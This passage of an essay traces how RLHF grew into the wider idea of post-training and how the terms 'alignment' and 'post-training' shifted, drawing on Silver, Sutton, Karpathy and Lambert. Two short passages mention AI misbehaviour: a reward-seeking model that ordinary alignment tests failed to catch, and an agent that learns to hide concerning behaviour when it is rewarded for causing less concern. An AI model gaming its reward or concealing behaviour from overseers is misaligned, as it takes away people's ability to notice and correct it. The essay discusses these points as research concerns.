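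Silver and Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. Suppose a model proposes a cake recipe. An expert can rate the recipe after reading it, which they call prejudgement, or someone can bake the cake and report how it tastes. The taster's report is a "grounded" reward because it measures a consequence of the recipe. An agent trained on prejudgement can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. RLHF usually relies on prejudgement, but people can also supply grounded rewards. The clicks of eBay's customers in the 2018 translation experiments were close to a grounded reward.

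Silver and Sutton also think RLHF let researchers bypass much of what the field of reinforcement learning had developed. In their view, human judges replaced value functions, which estimate future reward, and knowledge from human data reduced the need for exploration. They overstate the first point, because RLHF with PPO normally trains a critic, which is a value function. Their point about exploration is stronger, and Timbers made much the same criticism of RLHF.

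Their main example of the new approach is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. This supports their claim that experience can far outgrow human data, though AlphaProof also began with human data, as language models do.

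Sutton rejected that starting point in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.
2. Predicting the next token is not a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world.
3. Without a goal, no output is right or wrong. Pretraining therefore can't provide useful prior knowledge, since there is no truth for that knowledge to be about.
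4. Researchers who build on human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and methods that learn from experience and computation eventually overtake them.

Patel replied that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then give it a goal. Models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a kind of computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

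That concession weakens the third step. R1-Zero's base model could solve some AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. Once a verifier defined the right answers, this ability counted as prior knowledge in Sutton's sense, even though the model had acquired it without a goal. His exception for mathematics would also have to be broadened to cover coding agents, since they act on files and programs and observe the results.

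Sutton's objection is stronger for what happens after training. He says the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance, so an agent must keep learning about its own users and work. Most language models keep the same parameters throughout a conversation, and he told Patel that they make no changes when something unexpected happens. But his paper with Silver defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include adapting "in-context based on feedback". By that definition, a model that reads an error message and tries a different repair is learning from experience. The remaining dispute is about how long the learning lasts, since the model loses what it learned when the session ends.

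Karpathy (2025) responded within days in *Animals vs Ghosts*, observing that language-model researchers treat Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" almost as scripture. In the essay, Sutton argues that general methods that make use of more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers cite it in favor of scaling language models, but Sutton suspects that more general methods will beat those models next because the models depend so heavily on human text.

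Karpathy also questioned the comparison with animals that Sutton uses to show that learning doesn't require imitation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts" by a process very different from the one that produces brains. Evolution has also shaped animals before they start learning. If he is right, pretraining may do for a language model some of what evolution does for a newborn animal.

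Sutton has not changed his mind, and he has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton says he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Silver has left DeepMind to start the company Ineffable Intelligence.

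### How a safety method became the name of a training stage

RLHF began as a way to teach systems goals that are hard to specify. According to Lambert, the founding question was whether basic preference signals alone could guide a system through hard problems. This question also applies to systems other than chatbots.

InstructGPT gave RLHF a commercial use, because training a model toward what people prefer also helps make a product they like. Alignment research and product development overlap in this aim, but they diverge when people prefer a wrong answer. A safety researcher would consider that a failure of the method, while a company that measures only user satisfaction may not notice it.

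ChatGPT then made RLHF famous, and people began using the name for the training around it as well. Lambert writes that in early 2023 RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training as a whole. This looser use included supervised fine-tuning and later DPO, although neither is reinforcement learning by the two tests. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of post-training, but his textbook is still called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and its November 2026 version also covers verifiable rewards, tool use and on-policy distillation. The label had changed for the wider audience too. The podcast Latent Space first invited Lambert to explain RLHF, then brought him back for *The RLVR Revolution*.

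The meaning of "alignment" changed in a similar way. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, Lambert traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI credited a "post-training alignment process" with making the model more factual and better at following desired behavior. In this usage, alignment is a step that a company completes before releasing a model. Alignment researchers usually mean a property that a model may lack even after that step. The difference matters for cases like Anthropic's reward-seeking model, whose misbehavior ordinary alignment tests mostly failed to detect.

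Silver and Sutton, who work outside the alignment community, suggest that an agent's reward could change in response to signs of human concern, so that people could correct a badly chosen goal by trial and error. They acknowledge that this offers no guarantee, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Their proposal works only if people can see the behavior that ought to concern them, and an alignment researcher would add that an agent rewarded for causing less concern might learn to hide that behavior.

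### Is post-training a field?

Lambert's Cornell talk treats post-training as a field. He speaks of its science, divides its history from 2022 to 2026 into standard recipes, and points out gaps in its open literature. The field also has a textbook with a codebase and a course. But few outsiders can do the most advanced work, and Lambert compares its rising cost to what happened in pretraining around 2023.

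Companies have also divided staff between pre-training and post-training. Nazneen Rajani told Quanta Magazine that soon after ChatGPT's release, the AI company Hugging Face dismissed some of its research staff. Her manager then told her that those who remained would work on one or the other. She may be describing the conversation in later vocabulary, since it took place before GPT-4 made the term "post-training" widely known.

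Post-training has no long-established conference comparable to ACL. DeepSeek published R1 in *Nature*, and most of the 2026 recipes appeared as company reports. Some related work goes to NLP venues. For example, the *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) include a student-workshop paper by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues on how to use compute efficiently when several models reason together, though one paper doesn't show how common such work is at those venues.

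Job titles are an even weaker guide to a researcher's field. Samuel Bowman, the last author of the 2022 survey, left a professorship at New York University for Anthropic, where his title, "member of technical staff", does not specify a field. The survey's first author, Julian Michael, ran a laboratory for safety, evaluations and alignment at Scale AI when Quanta interviewed him. He worried that NLP was becoming irrelevant and said, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now." Both examples date from 2025, and neither man called himself a post-training researcher.

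Post-training therefore looks more like an occupation than a discipline. People who work on it share tools, recipes and a textbook, but their methods have little in common except that they come after pretraining, and mid-training has blurred the boundary between pretraining and post-training.

### What the labels change

Labels affect who gets credit. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler's 2018 experiment with translation ratings came close to RLHF a year before OpenAI's researchers applied the method to GPT-2. Their work was part of the machine translation literature, and the name "RLHF" became attached to OpenAI's line of research. Latent Space credits *Tülu 3* with first proposing RLVR, despite earlier work by Xu and colleagues. Naming the method and sharing the data and code probably helped the reputation of Lambert and his colleagues more than being first would have.

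The same history offers some evidence that labels change the research itself, though this is harder to show. Kreutzer's group judged its translation models mainly by BLEU, as was normal in its field, while Ouyang and colleagues relied on labelers' preferences and customers' requests. The two groups used similar algorithms but inherited different ideas of what to measure, and only the work of Ouyang's group led directly to a general assistant. That group also had more money and larger models, so the difference in outcome can't be attributed to research culture alone.

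Peer review is a more direct route. Bender says that reviewers dismiss papers as uninteresting if they don't use large language models or if they study one language in careful detail. In LMU's *Comment 112*, a researcher made a similar complaint for a panel at ACL 2022 and described rejecting a paper for not using transformers as a typical verdict. If such reviews are common, a young researcher has good reason to choose another topic. Michael and colleagues warn that researchers can also avoid topics because they wrongly believe their colleagues don't value them. Their respondents did overestimate support for scaling by 30 points.

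These complaints come from people who oppose the trend, and they don't measure how often it happens. In her address, Bender also lists eight papers from ACL 2024 that she says have nothing to do with AI, including work on Thai grammar and on speech recognition for Mvskoke, a Native American language. The conference evidently still included such research, though four of the eight papers were in the student workshop. Goldberg thinks she really means they have nothing to do with language models or machine learning. But machine learning can't be what separates these papers from AI research, since the title of the Mvskoke paper refers to fine-tuning speech-recognition models.

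Hugging Face's decision had the most direct effect on what people studied, because the company gave its researchers two labels to choose from. But ChatGPT had just shown that a trained assistant could attract enormous demand, which would probably have moved the researchers toward the same work whatever the company called it.
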